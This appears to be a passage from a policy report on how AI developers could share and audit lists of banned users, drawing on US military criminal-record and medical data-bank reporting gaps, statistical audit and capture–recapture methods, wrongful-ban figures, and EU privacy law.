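When someone buys a gun from a licensed dealer in the United States, the dealer asks the FBI to check whether the sale is legal. The check draws on criminal records that police forces across the country send to the FBI. For a member of the armed forces, the records are a fingerprint card and a final disposition report, which gives the outcome of the case.

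Military investigators and police have to send both. The Defense Department first required this of its criminal investigators in 1987 and extended the requirement to all its police organisations in 1998, with a 15-day deadline. Fingerprints let the FBI connect a new record to the right person even if the name has changed. The dealer's check, however, searches by the buyer's name and other personal details, and can find only records that somebody has sent.

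In November 2017 Devin Kelley attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, and killed more than two dozen people. His conviction for domestic abuse while in the Air Force should have prevented him from buying a gun. The Air Force had not reported the conviction to the FBI, so the background check did not flag him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army, Navy, Air Force, and Marine Corps failed to submit records*. Better matching could not have flagged him either, because the conviction was missing from the records being searched.

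The department's inspector general had just finished gathering evidence on this problem when the attack happened. Investigators searched the FBI's records for all 2,502 service members whom courts-martial had convicted of relevant offences in 2015 and 2016. The table gives the results from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Fingerprint Card and Final Disposition Report Submissions* (2017).

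| Organisation | Convicted offenders | Fingerprint cards missing | Final reports missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army criminal investigators | 768 | 159 (21%) | 264 (34%) |
| Army military police | 180 | 103 (57%) | 121 (67%) |
| Navy criminal investigators | 631 | 159 (25%) | 203 (32%) |
| Navy security forces | 51 | 38 (75%) | 40 (78%) |
| Air Force special investigators | 588 | 12 (2%) | 13 (2%) |
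| Air Force security forces | 155 | 93 (60%) | 93 (60%) |
| Marine Corps, all police | 129 | 37 (29%) | 46 (36%) |
| Total | 2,502 | 601 (24%) | 780 (31%) |

The two Air Force organisations had the same duty to send records to the same database, yet one failed to send 2% of its cards and the other 60%. In the Army and Navy, too, the specialist investigators did much better than the ordinary police. This suggests that internal routines mattered a great deal, though the auditors said they had not determined the exact causes (Government Executive, 2017).

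The auditors did find several weaknesses in the Army. Its records centre sent back cards that were illegible, unsigned or undated but didn't track whether units returned them, so an incomplete card could end up never reaching the FBI. The Army's police school taught students to take fingerprints as evidence, but not that they also had to submit the cards to the FBI. When criminal investigators received electronic scanners that sent fingerprints directly to the FBI, the records centre could no longer tell which ones had been sent, and nobody else had a central view of what was missing.

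Audits had been finding the same fault for twenty years. In 1997 the inspector general estimated that the Army had failed to send fingerprint cards in about 82% of cases, the Navy in 83% and the Air Force in 38%. An audit published in 2015 covered three services, not including the Army, and found that 28% of cards were missing for convictions between 2010 and 2012. The comparable figure for those three services in 2015 and 2016 was 22%. The Air Force's rate fell from 31% to 14%, but the Navy's rose from 21% to 29%.

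Reform came faster after Sutherland Springs. The DoD Office of Inspector General's 2020 follow-up, *Evaluation of DoD Law Enforcement Organization Submissions of Criminal History Information*, found that every military police organisation except the Navy security forces had introduced new procedures, training and supervision. Gaps remained in DNA samples and sex-offender records. Myers (2020) reported that the Air Force had sent the FBI details of only 80% of its convicted sex offenders, and the Marine Corps 84%.

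The 2017 audit excluded people whom investigators had good reason to suspect but no court had convicted, although the services had to submit fingerprints for many of them too. It did not establish how many of the people with missing records later bought guns, or how many the law would have barred from doing so.

### The National Practitioner Data Bank

The National Practitioner Data Bank is a confidential US register that hospitals consult before letting a doctor or other health worker practise. It opened in 1990 and records malpractice payments, actions by state licensing boards, and decisions by hospitals to restrict what a doctor may do. Around 2000, malpractice payments made up 79% of the reports and hospital restrictions only 5%, according to Relias Media's *Inaccurate, outdated, and flawed*.

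Hospitals must report any restriction on a doctor that lasts more than 30 days and results from the doctor's competence or conduct. A hospital that doesn't report risks losing its legal protection when it reviews its doctors' work. Hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs must also tell the doctor about a planned report and let the doctor discuss its contents before they send it. Matching a report to a doctor is comparatively easy because doctors apply for jobs under their own names and hold licences that a hospital can verify.

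Many hospitals have never reported anyone. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the federal health department, found that about 75% of US hospitals reported no restrictions between September 1990 and December 1993. By December 2007 the share was still almost 50%, according to Public Citizen's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*. Coronis Health (2023), which sells services to hospitals, attributes a more recent figure of about 45% to the government.

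These percentages are very weak evidence that reporting has improved. A hospital leaves the "never reported" group as soon as it sends one report, so the share would tend to fall even if reporting got no better. A small hospital may also have had nobody to report, while a hospital that has reported one doctor may have concealed ten more.

*National Practitioner Data Bank*, a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that the agency in charge of the data bank had tried and failed to measure how many reports were missing. The agency had concentrated on malpractice payments, although earlier studies had identified hospital restrictions as the more pressing gap. Three federal health agencies had also failed to submit as many as 474 malpractice cases over several years, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *OIG Report Cites Feds* (2005).

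A GAO audit of five veterans' hospitals found that they should have reported nine doctors between October 2013 and March 2017 but failed to report eight of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

A later audit, GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2026), covered five veterans' hospitals from January 2020 to July 2024. Auditors asked each hospital for a list of staff whose care it had reviewed or whom it had reported. They then read the minutes of the hospitals' committees and found 16 people missing from the lists. Of the 104 people identified in total, seven had documented concerns about their care, but their hospitals had never begun the process of deciding whether to report them. Some officials had misread the policy, and others could give no reason.

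A wrong label can keep somebody off a list. One of the hospitals suspended a staff member over clinical concerns but recorded the suspension as administrative, a category meant for matters such as long illness. The person resigned during the investigation, which should have started the process for the Data Bank but didn't because of the wrong category. Another hospital may have made the opposite error by skipping the required hearing before it reported somebody who had retired.

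Veterans' hospitals report to state licensing boards through a related process, and those reports were often late. Hospitals are supposed to finish them within 100 days, but 18 of the 28 took longer, and the slowest took 763 days. During that time, another hospital could have hired the person without learning of the concerns.

The GAO did not choose the five hospitals at random, so its results can't be used to estimate a national rate. Since the auditors relied on lists and minutes, they could have missed any doctor whose poor care never reached a committee.

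### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have no general duty to send one another records of their bans, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary. Without a duty, an auditor can count the records a company sends but can't tell which others it should have sent. But the military and hospital audits show how weak a duty can be without supervision. Nearly a decade after the Defense Department first required its investigators to report, the Army and Navy were still sending fewer than one in five of the required fingerprint cards.

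Companies may also have a reason not to report people. A hospital that reports a dangerous doctor reveals that it employed one, and a developer that reports a user for planning violence reveals what its chatbot was used for. Requiring companies to submit reports would counter this reluctance, and it need not mean requiring them to turn away the people reported. BSR warned that legal pressure to act on every Lantern signal could deter companies from taking part or lead them to act automatically, which would remove the human review that both voluntary schemes rely on.

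Verified identity carries over least well to AI. A doctor who moves to another hospital still needs a licence, and a soldier's fingerprints don't change, but most AI customers can open an account with an email address and perhaps a phone number. A list of banned AI users would therefore probably miss many people even if every developer sent every record. Lantern is a more realistic guide. The Tech Coalition now encourages companies to share several details about each offender, so that one is more likely to match, and to prioritise recent cases.

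Developers could partly solve the problem of definitions themselves. Lantern and GIFCT both cover a narrow subject and give members common labels, while leaving each company to apply its own policies. Developers could do the same for a few serious grounds, such as seeking help with a biological weapon. Copying the Data Bank would need more care, because a report there can depend on which penalty the hospital chose. If only a permanent ban required a record, a developer could avoid creating the record by throttling the account instead. Changing the labels would also make it hard to compare one year with the next, as GIFCT's expanding criteria do.

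Developers could require outside audits as a condition of joining a list, without any new law. The auditor would need to start from records that exist independently of the list, as the inspector general did with court-martial convictions and the GAO did with committee minutes. At an AI developer, these might be investigators' case files, appeals or referrals to the police. The developer would have to keep enough of the original evidence for the auditor to judge each case, which may conflict with promises to delete users' conversations. Because a large developer bans far too many accounts for an auditor to review each one, it would also need to keep the list short or let the auditor work from a sample.

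## Estimating how many records a shared list lacks

An auditor who can read a developer's ban log can measure fairly precisely how many logged bans never reached a shared list. Finding out how many bans the developer never logged is harder. Estimating how many people nobody banned is harder still, because the answer depends on assumptions that the auditor can't check against the data. No published study appears to have applied these methods to bans by AI developers, though researchers have used some of them on lists of fraudulent websites.

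### Gaps and the data that reveal them

| Gap | Data needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The developer logged a ban but never forwarded it | The ban log and the shared list | Random audit |
| The developer closed an account but never logged the ban | Billing, login or appeal records | Comparison with the ban log |
| A check missed a returning person | Test records with known answers | Seeded tests |
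| Somebody later deleted or changed a record | Earlier hashes of the log | Append-only log |
| Nobody banned the person | Several developers' ban logs, or a random sample of accounts | Capture–recapture |

Developers and the list's operator hold nearly all of this data, so little can be measured without their help. Sometimes outsiders need only persuade two companies to share their lists. The researcher Tyler Moore did this with two companies that banks hire to remove phishing pages, which imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, the company responsible for protecting a bank was unaware of more than a third of the pages impersonating banks. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Moore's co-author wrote that such companies expected to remove sites within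 hours, but the sites lasted a few days on average. He thought the lack of cooperation partly explained the difference.

A comparison like this gives only a minimum number of missing records, because it can't count pages that neither company found. The same limit applies when one organisation compares several detection methods. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched public software projects for changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Searching for the tool's own account found only 3% to 4% of the changes found by all the methods combined. The account search's share of all such changes could be even lower, since some may have escaped every method.

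### Auditing the ban log

Suppose a developer failed to forward a fraction *f* of its logged bans to the shared list. Each ban in a random sample from the log is on the list with probability 1 − *f*, so a sample of *n* bans includes at least one missing ban with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding a missing ban requires a sample of 149 if *f* is 2%, 29 if *f* is 10%, and 598 if *f* is 0.5%. These sample sizes are nearly the same for a log of 50,000 bans as for a log of 11 million.

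If all 149 bans are on the list, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer failed to forward at most about 2% of its bans. If three are missing, the best estimate of the share not forwarded is 2%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 bans to estimate a 2% gap to within half a percentage point.

The auditor should choose the sample, and the developer should fix the contents of the log beforehand so that nobody can fill the gaps after learning which bans the auditor will check. They also need to agree on which bans the developer should have forwarded, and by when, because a late record looks the same as a missing one. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*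 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports a median delay of 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X in the second half of 2025. An audit a week after the decisions would have counted many of those records as missing.

This audit can't find a ban that the developer never logged, because the sample comes from the log. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 people, logs 900 of the bans and forwards 882 of those. The audit will estimate a gap of about 2%, but the list lacks 118 of the 1,000 bans, or nearly 12%.

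To find the other 100, the auditor has to start from records other than the log, as the military and hospital auditors did. The auditor could use closed logins, refunds and emails telling customers about a ban, though each source has gaps. A free account, for example, produces no refund. None of these sources would include a person the developer never noticed, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker on her second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

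### Planting test records

An auditor can also plant invented cases and check how the system handles them. Failures are easy to recognise because the auditor knows the right outcome in advance. What the test measures depends on the stage at which the case enters the system.

| What the auditor plants | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| An account that breaks a rule | Detection, the decision and recording |
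| An invented ban in a developer's log | Forwarding |
| An invented record on the shared list, then a similar new account at another developer | Matching and action |
| A correction to an invented record | Whether every recipient applies it |

The formula for audits also applies here. An auditor who plants 59 bans and finds them all on the list can be 95% confident that the loss rate for such bans is below about 5%. If 40 of 50 planted accounts are matched, the estimated recall is 80%, with a plausible range of 66% to 90%.

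*Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of this kind on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies. The researchers set up their own phishing sites, and even the best companies missed 30% of them. VirusTotal also didn't update its results immediately after a scan, and some companies' own scanners gave different results from the ones it displayed. A user who looked up a site could therefore get a wrong answer even if a security company had detected it. Someone auditing a shared list of banned users would similarly want to check both the first developer's decision and what reached the list.

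Staff or software may recognise the test cases. Invented accounts often share a payment card or network address, appear in batches and lack a history of ordinary use. They may also be labelled to make them easy to delete later. A developer that recognises them could forward each one by hand and get an excellent score. A developer could also get a poor score by accident if its software excludes anything labelled as a test from the normal process.

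As a safeguard, the auditor can compare the planted bans with an audit of real ones. If 58 of 60 planted bans reach the list but only 120 of 200 similar real bans do, then probably either the developer is treating the planted ones differently or the auditor has made them too easy. Varying the cases and keeping their details from the staff who process them would help. But auditors can only plant kinds of evasion they have thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that the list catches people who use other methods.

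The phone numbers and other identifiers in the test records also have to belong to the auditor. Otherwise, a developer might refuse a real customer because of an invented ban.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

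Suppose developer A has flagged 400 actors in a year, developer B has flagged 300, and 60 are on both lists. An actor here is a person or group, however many accounts it uses. A flagged 60 of B's 300 actors, or 20%. If B's list is a fair sample of all actors as far as A's chances of catching them are concerned, A has flagged about 20% of the whole population. Its 400 actors are then a fifth of the total, which gives 2,000. In general, with lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ and an overlap of *m*, the estimate is:

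*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

| | On B's list | Not on B's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's list | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Not on A's list | 240 | 1,360 (estimated) | 1,600 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Together the developers have flagged 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 actors, so a combined list would cover 32% of the estimated total.

This formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, tends to give slightly too high a number when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

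*N* = (401 × 301 / 61) − 1 ≈ 1,978

Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total number of actors is roughly 1,570 to 2,380, so the combined list would cover between 27% and 41% of them. If both lists were a quarter as long, the expected overlap would be about four actors, too few for a useful estimate.

### Five populations that produce the same lists

The range above accounts only for chance. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out four assumptions of the two-list method: nobody enters or leaves the population between the lists, everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and nobody makes a mistake in matching the two. Bans by AI developers would probably violate all four.

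Each situation in this table would typically produce lists of 400 and 300 records with 60 apparent matches, and so the same estimate of 2,000.

| Situation | True number of actors |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 2,000 |
| B flagged 30 of the 60 shared actors only because A told it about them | 3,600 |
| There are 400 careless actors, whom A and B catch 40% and 30% of the time, and 3,600 careful ones, whom they catch about 7% and 5% of the time | 4,000 |
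| 500 actors use both services, 500 use only A's and 500 use only B's | 1,500 |
| 80 actors are on both lists, but the check missed 20 of the matches | 1,500 |

Tips between developers make the lists dependent. Without A's tips, B would have had 270 actors and an overlap of 30, giving 400 × 270 / 30 = 3,600. Developers that share more information will therefore seem to be missing fewer actors, even if the information leads only to people one of them had already flagged. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such people "precaptured", because they reached the second list by referral and give no information about the size of the population. Differences in how careful people are have the same effect even when the developers have no contact, because careless people tend to be on both lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology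 of infectious diseases* gives the general rule that positive dependence makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high.

The estimate is too high when some actors use only A and others use only B, because these actors lengthen the two lists but can never be in the overlap. In the table, A catches 40% of its 1,000 actors and B catches 30% of its 1,000, but only the 500 who use both can appear on both lists. If every one-service actor used A, the estimate would still be right. The estimate leaves out people who use neither A nor B, because they cannot appear on either list.

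Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* that no method can reliably count people who have almost no chance of being on any list. They recommend estimating only the "observable" population, the people whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above a stated threshold. It would be more honest for developers to publish this estimate, although the people it excludes may be the most skilled at avoiding detection.

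Missed matches also make the estimate too high. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a count in seven Cambodian cities, lists unrecognised matches as one cause of overestimation. In *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, which compared police and hospital records, the choice of matching criteria affected the result much more than uneven capture did. The problem would be worse for banned users, who have a reason to change their details. In the earlier example of matching by device and city, the check found only 8% of people who took precautions. At that rate, it would find only about five of 60 true matches, and the estimate would rise to 24,000.

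A developer can correct for matching errors if it knows how common they are. The true overlap is roughly the number of reported matches multiplied by the check's precision and divided by its recall. If there are 60 reported matches, all correct, and recall is 75%, the estimate is 80. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) proposes a correction for such errors that also helps researchers decide how many records they need to match again. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) instead infers the error rates from the number of links each record receives, so reviewers would not have to read the cases.

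The estimate can depend as much on what is counted as on the assumptions. *Fishing for phishes* (2007), the closest precedent for a study of banned users, applied capture–recapture to two lists of phishing sites over 80 days. It grouped attacks with similar behaviour into scams and estimated that the lists had captured about 40% of them. For blocks of 256 neighbouring network addresses, the estimate was about 80%. A list of banned users could likewise include most of the network addresses that resellers use but miss many of the resellers.

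### Why a third list may not settle the matter

With three lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, so the French review recommends using at least three. The results still depend on what the statisticians assume about the people on none of the lists.

Jones and colleagues demonstrated this with three lists of people in England who used heroin or crack cocaine. The lists, from drug treatment, arrests and probation, together included 192,551 people. Four models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model favoured the highest total, which experts considered infeasible. When the researchers added a fourth list, from prisons, the best-fitting model gave an estimate of 1.6 million.

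Jones and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 in which some people were referred from one list to another. The standard model estimated the population at 306,500. A model that correctly described the referrals estimated it at 199,800, but nobody could have identified that model as the right one from the data alone. They therefore advise researchers to avoid sources that refer people to one another, or to record the date and origin of each entry. Developers could easily record these details if they began before they started sharing records.

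*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) argues that every estimate of this kind needs an assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people on none, and that data from the lists can't test this assumption. Researchers who can't justify an assumption from what they know of the lists should not give an estimate. For AI developers, giving no estimate would often be the right choice. Even treating the 2,000 in the example as a minimum isn't safe, because actors who use only one service and missed matches can both make it too high.

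### Using a random sample as the second list

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by making one of its two lists a random sample. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) calls such a sample an anchor stream. Random selection makes the sample independent of the existing list by design. To estimate the total, the developer divides the number of new cases in the sample by the probability of selection, then adds the number of cases already known.

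Suppose a developer has a million accounts and has banned 2,000 of them for serious misuse. It picks 10,000 accounts (1%) at random, and reviewers find 15 serious offenders it had not banned. The estimated total number of serious offenders is 2,000 + 15/0.01 = 3,500, so the developer has banned about 57% of them. Allowing for sampling error, the total is roughly 2,700 to 4,300.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) gives conditions for using such samples in disease testing. Researchers must draw the sample after ordinary testing has finished, so that the sample can't influence who gets tested. They must be able to reach almost everyone selected, and the test must be accurate. A developer would have trouble meeting the last two conditions, because it may be unable to read the conversations of customers who use its models through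 another company's cloud, and a reviewer can easily mistake a security researcher for a criminal.

The method also takes a lot of reviewers' time when offences are rare. If only one account in 10,000 belongs to an undetected offender, reviewers would have to examine about 150,000 accounts to find 15. At five minutes each, this would take 12,500 hours, and nearly all the people whose conversations they read would be innocent. The method makes more sense for one high-risk feature with a few thousand users than for a whole chatbot.

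### Random loss and selective withholding

Records may be missing because software failed, someone forgot a form, or a company chose not to send them. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) warns that the EU's system allows selective disclosure because platforms report on themselves. A voluntary list of banned users would have the same weakness.

Random faults should affect different kinds of ban about equally, and an auditor can test this. Suppose the auditor samples 200 bans of individual customers and 200 bans of business customers. The developer forwarded 180 of the first group (90%) and 120 of the second (60%), so the difference is 30 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, uses the overall forwarding rate of 75%:

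√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

The difference is 0.30/0.043, or about seven standard errors. If the developer forwarded both kinds of ban at the same rate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred billion audits. Smaller differences need more caution, because an auditor who compares 20 categories with one another makes 190 comparisons, and about nine or ten of them will show a difference of at least two standard errors even if the developer forwards every category at the same rate.

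The test shows that the developer forwards fewer bans of business customers, but not why. The company may be protecting valuable clients, or its lawyers may have advised against telling competitors who its customers are, for the antitrust reasons described earlier. The difference may also be unrelated to customer type, as in this breakdown of the same 400 bans by the office that handled them.

| | Individual customers | Business customers |
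|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 168 of 175 forwarded (96%) | 48 of 50 forwarded (96%) |
| Office 2 | 12 of 25 forwarded (48%) | 72 of 150 forwarded (48%) |
| Total | 180 of 200 forwarded (90%) | 120 of 200 forwarded (60%) |

Each office treats both kinds of customer the same, but Office 2 rarely forwards bans and handles most of the business ones. This is plausible, because the audit of military criminal records found a similar contrast between police organisations with the same duty. The breakdown doesn't prove innocence, since a manager could have sent the business cases to Office 2 because it rarely forwards anything. To establish a motive, an auditor would need other evidence, such as written instructions, interviews, or a sudden fall in forwarding after a particular meeting.

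### Append-only logs and reconciled counts

An append-only log lets people add entries but reveals any attempt to delete or change them. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The developer regularly gives the latest hash to outsiders, such as the other members of the shared list. If the developer later removes a ban from March, it can no longer reproduce the hash it gave them in April. It corrects a mistake by adding an entry that cancels the old one. Trujillo and colleagues suggest hashing platforms' transparency reports for a similar reason.

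A developer can prove that a ban is in a log without showing members the entries. With a common design called a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, the proof for one ban in a log of 11.4 million needs about 24 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data.

The log proves only that an entry existed when the developer shared the hash and that nobody has altered it since. A developer can still leave out a ban from the start or enter a false reason for one. It could also show different members different versions of the log, so members have to compare the hashes they receive. Numbering closed accounts in sequence would help, because a jump from 1,041 to 1,043 would reveal a missing entry. But this works only if the software assigns the number automatically whenever an account closes.

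Comparing the developer's counts with the list operator's takes less work. Each month the developer reports how many bans it logged and how many it sent, and the operator reports how many it received and how many it deleted. If the developer logged 10,000 eligible bans and sent 9,800, but the operator received 9,750, then 200 were never sent and 50 were lost in transit.

Platforms in the EU system publish totals as well as sending individual records to a database, so the two can be compared. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against non-advertising content that broke its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 0.17 million in the database. In some other cases, the database held more actions than the platform reported. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions in response to outside notices of illegal content, while the database held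 nearly 1.8 million.

Trujillo and colleagues could not tell whether these gaps came from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law. They also could not detect actions that a platform had left out of both its report and the database. Totals can also match when the underlying records differ. YouTube's two counts of actions against advertisements differed by less than 2%, but its two counts of how many of those actions involved automation differed widely. On a list of banned users, 100 missing records and 100 duplicates would leave the total unchanged. Developers would still need to audit a sample of records after reconciling the totals.

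### The smallest useful study

A first study of AI developers would need two companies, one independent auditor and one narrow reason for a ban, such as writing malware. It could have five steps.

1. The developers agree on what counts as a case and list each actor once, however many accounts it used. They then give the auditor a hash of their ban logs for the past year.
2. For each actor, they record the date of the ban and whether they found the actor themselves or acted on a tip.
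3. They compare the logs using a private protocol that reveals only the size of the overlap. The auditor also takes 100 actors from one log and searches for them by hand in the other, to estimate how many matches the protocol missed.
4. For the next six months, the developers forward new bans on the chosen ground to each other. The auditor then checks 149 bans from each log to see whether they arrived, and 149 closed accounts at each company to see whether staff logged the bans.
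5. The auditor publishes the overlap, the two kinds of gap and a range of population estimates under different assumptions. If none of the assumptions is defensible, the auditor publishes no population estimate.

The developers have to measure the overlap before they start forwarding, because forwarding would make the logs dependent. They also need enough cases. Lists of about 400 and 300 would be sufficient if the overlap were around 60, but a ground for banning that produces only a few dozen bans a year would provide enough for the audit but not for the population estimate.

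The audit in the fourth step covers 596 records. At 20 minutes each, it would take one person about 200 hours, or five weeks, not counting the manual search. If no second company agreed to take part, a single developer could still have an auditor compare its closed accounts with its ban log.

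## Wrong listings, privacy law and appeals

Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, and in June OpenAI admitted that it had suspended some accounts by mistake. Neither company has published how many of its bans are wrong. A shared list would pass such mistakes on to other developers. Privacy law limits what a developer may disclose, and it gives some listed people a way to object.

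### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published figures for four half-year periods.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals / appeals | Reversals / bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
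| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign against unexplained bans, quotes the figures for late 2025 correctly, but they are now out of date. In the following six months, bans rose eightfold and reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain these increases. It may have closed many innocent users' accounts at once, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

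Other developers publish less. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for account records without content in the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI also files reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figure does not show how many bans it issued. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that violations leading to a ban were typically found through manual review and that a person read each appeal, but it gave no error rate for bans. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources* found only general account and advertising procedures for Google, none specific to its AI services.

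### Why these figures are not error rates

An innocent paying customer is probably much more likely to appeal than a reseller with thousands of disposable accounts, so people who appeal are not typical of everyone banned. Dividing reversals by all bans, rather than by appeals, treats the 11 million bans without an appeal as correct, though some of those people may have missed the email or given up.

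Disposable accounts also make the ratio of reversals to bans look reassuringly low. Suppose resellers and spammers ran 10 million (an invented number) of the 11.4 million banned accounts. If all 42,000 reversals concerned the other 1.4 million, then 3% of genuine customers' bans would have been reversed, about eight times the published ratio.

A reversal also doesn't always mean that the ban was a mistake. A developer may reinstate someone who has since turned 18, or give a customer a second chance. And a reviewer may uphold a wrong ban after seeing the same misleading evidence as the first reviewer. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. This is nearly three times Anthropic's latest reversal rate, but it doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic may reject more valid appeals,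 and the platforms' figure also includes decisions to remove posts.

A developer could measure its error rate by asking new reviewers to re-examine a random sample of bans, without telling them which users had appealed. No developer appears to have published such an error rate.

### Mistaken and disputed bans in 2026

The clearest case of wrong bans came from a fault at OpenAI on 5 June. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that OpenAI acknowledged "incorrectly suspended" accounts about two hours after its first notice. It was still finding more that evening, and declared the matter closed about 17 hours after the first notice. OpenAI did not say how many people it had suspended.

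Some users said that appealing early had made things worse. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, wrote that OpenAI had rejected an appeal before the general fix and then refused to reopen it. A support representative replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension, that specialists had reviewed it manually, and that the decision was final. Outsiders can't tell who is right. In another forum post, *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a user complained that the rejection of an appeal came in an "AI-assisted support" message. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 statement about human review, unless a person made the decision and software only sent the message.

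Users reported another wave of account closures on 7 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified and adds that some people lost access to years of stored chats. One Reddit user claimed that OpenAI had closed an account over a suspected link to a previously closed one and rejected the appeal in about an hour, according to the Russian article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения*. This could be a false match, or a correct match that the user disputes. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the article appeared.

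Security researchers complained too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports a claim by a user known as log4j that OpenAI banned them under its cyber abuse rules for using its coding tool, Codex, to examine Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said that nobody should lose an account just for reverse-engineering a device, and called the restrictions largely accidental. He did not confirm that this ban was wrong.

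A ban can also cover people who did nothing wrong. In an unverified post from April, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme reported that Anthropic had suspended all of the roughly 70 Claude users at an agricultural technology company. If a developer recorded such a ban against each user individually, it could follow an employee to a new job.

### How a wrong record spreads

If one developer wrongly bans somebody and sends the record to five others, six companies have to correct it. If Anthropic had sent all its bans from early 2026 to five developers, its 42,000 reversals would have required 252,000 corrections. If each recipient independently applied 95% of them, about 9,500 of the cleared accounts would still be on at least one company's list. At 99%, about 2,100 would still be listed.

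Copied records can also make one judgement look like two. Suppose developer C puts the odds that a customer is dangerous at 1 to 20, and thinks an investigation is ten times as likely to end in a ban for a dangerous customer as for a harmless one. Bans by A and B after separate investigations would raise the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. But if B banned the customer only because A had, there was just one investigation and the odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If C then refused the customer, it would probably be refusing a harmless one.

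If A reverses a mistaken ban but B keeps the ban it based on A's, A's software may find B's record and close the account again. To prevent this, each record has to name the investigation it relies on, so that withdrawing A's finding also removes every record based on it.

Bans for suspected links to other banned users need particular care. If a developer wrongly links a woman's account to her banned flatmate's and lists her too, the list will include her phone number and payment card, which may then match her relatives' accounts. Developers could prevent this by sharing only bans for a person's own conduct.

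### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to developers that offer services to people in the EU, even from abroad. Every disclosure of personal data needs a legal basis. Few people would consent to being listed as banned users, so a developer would probably rely on "legitimate interests" instead. It would need to show that it or another company had a genuine interest, that the disclosure was necessary, and that the person's interests did not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Sharing a token from a payment card used for repeated fraud would be much easier to justify than sharing a teenager's conversations.

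Article 10 is a bigger obstacle. It allows companies to process data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that this covers information about a prosecution even if the offence was never proved. It is less clear whether a company's own suspicion counts without a prosecution, and national laws differ. On a cautious reading, "this person tried to write ransomware" describes an alleged offence and is covered, so the records with the strongest safety case for sharing would be the hardest to share lawfully in Europe.

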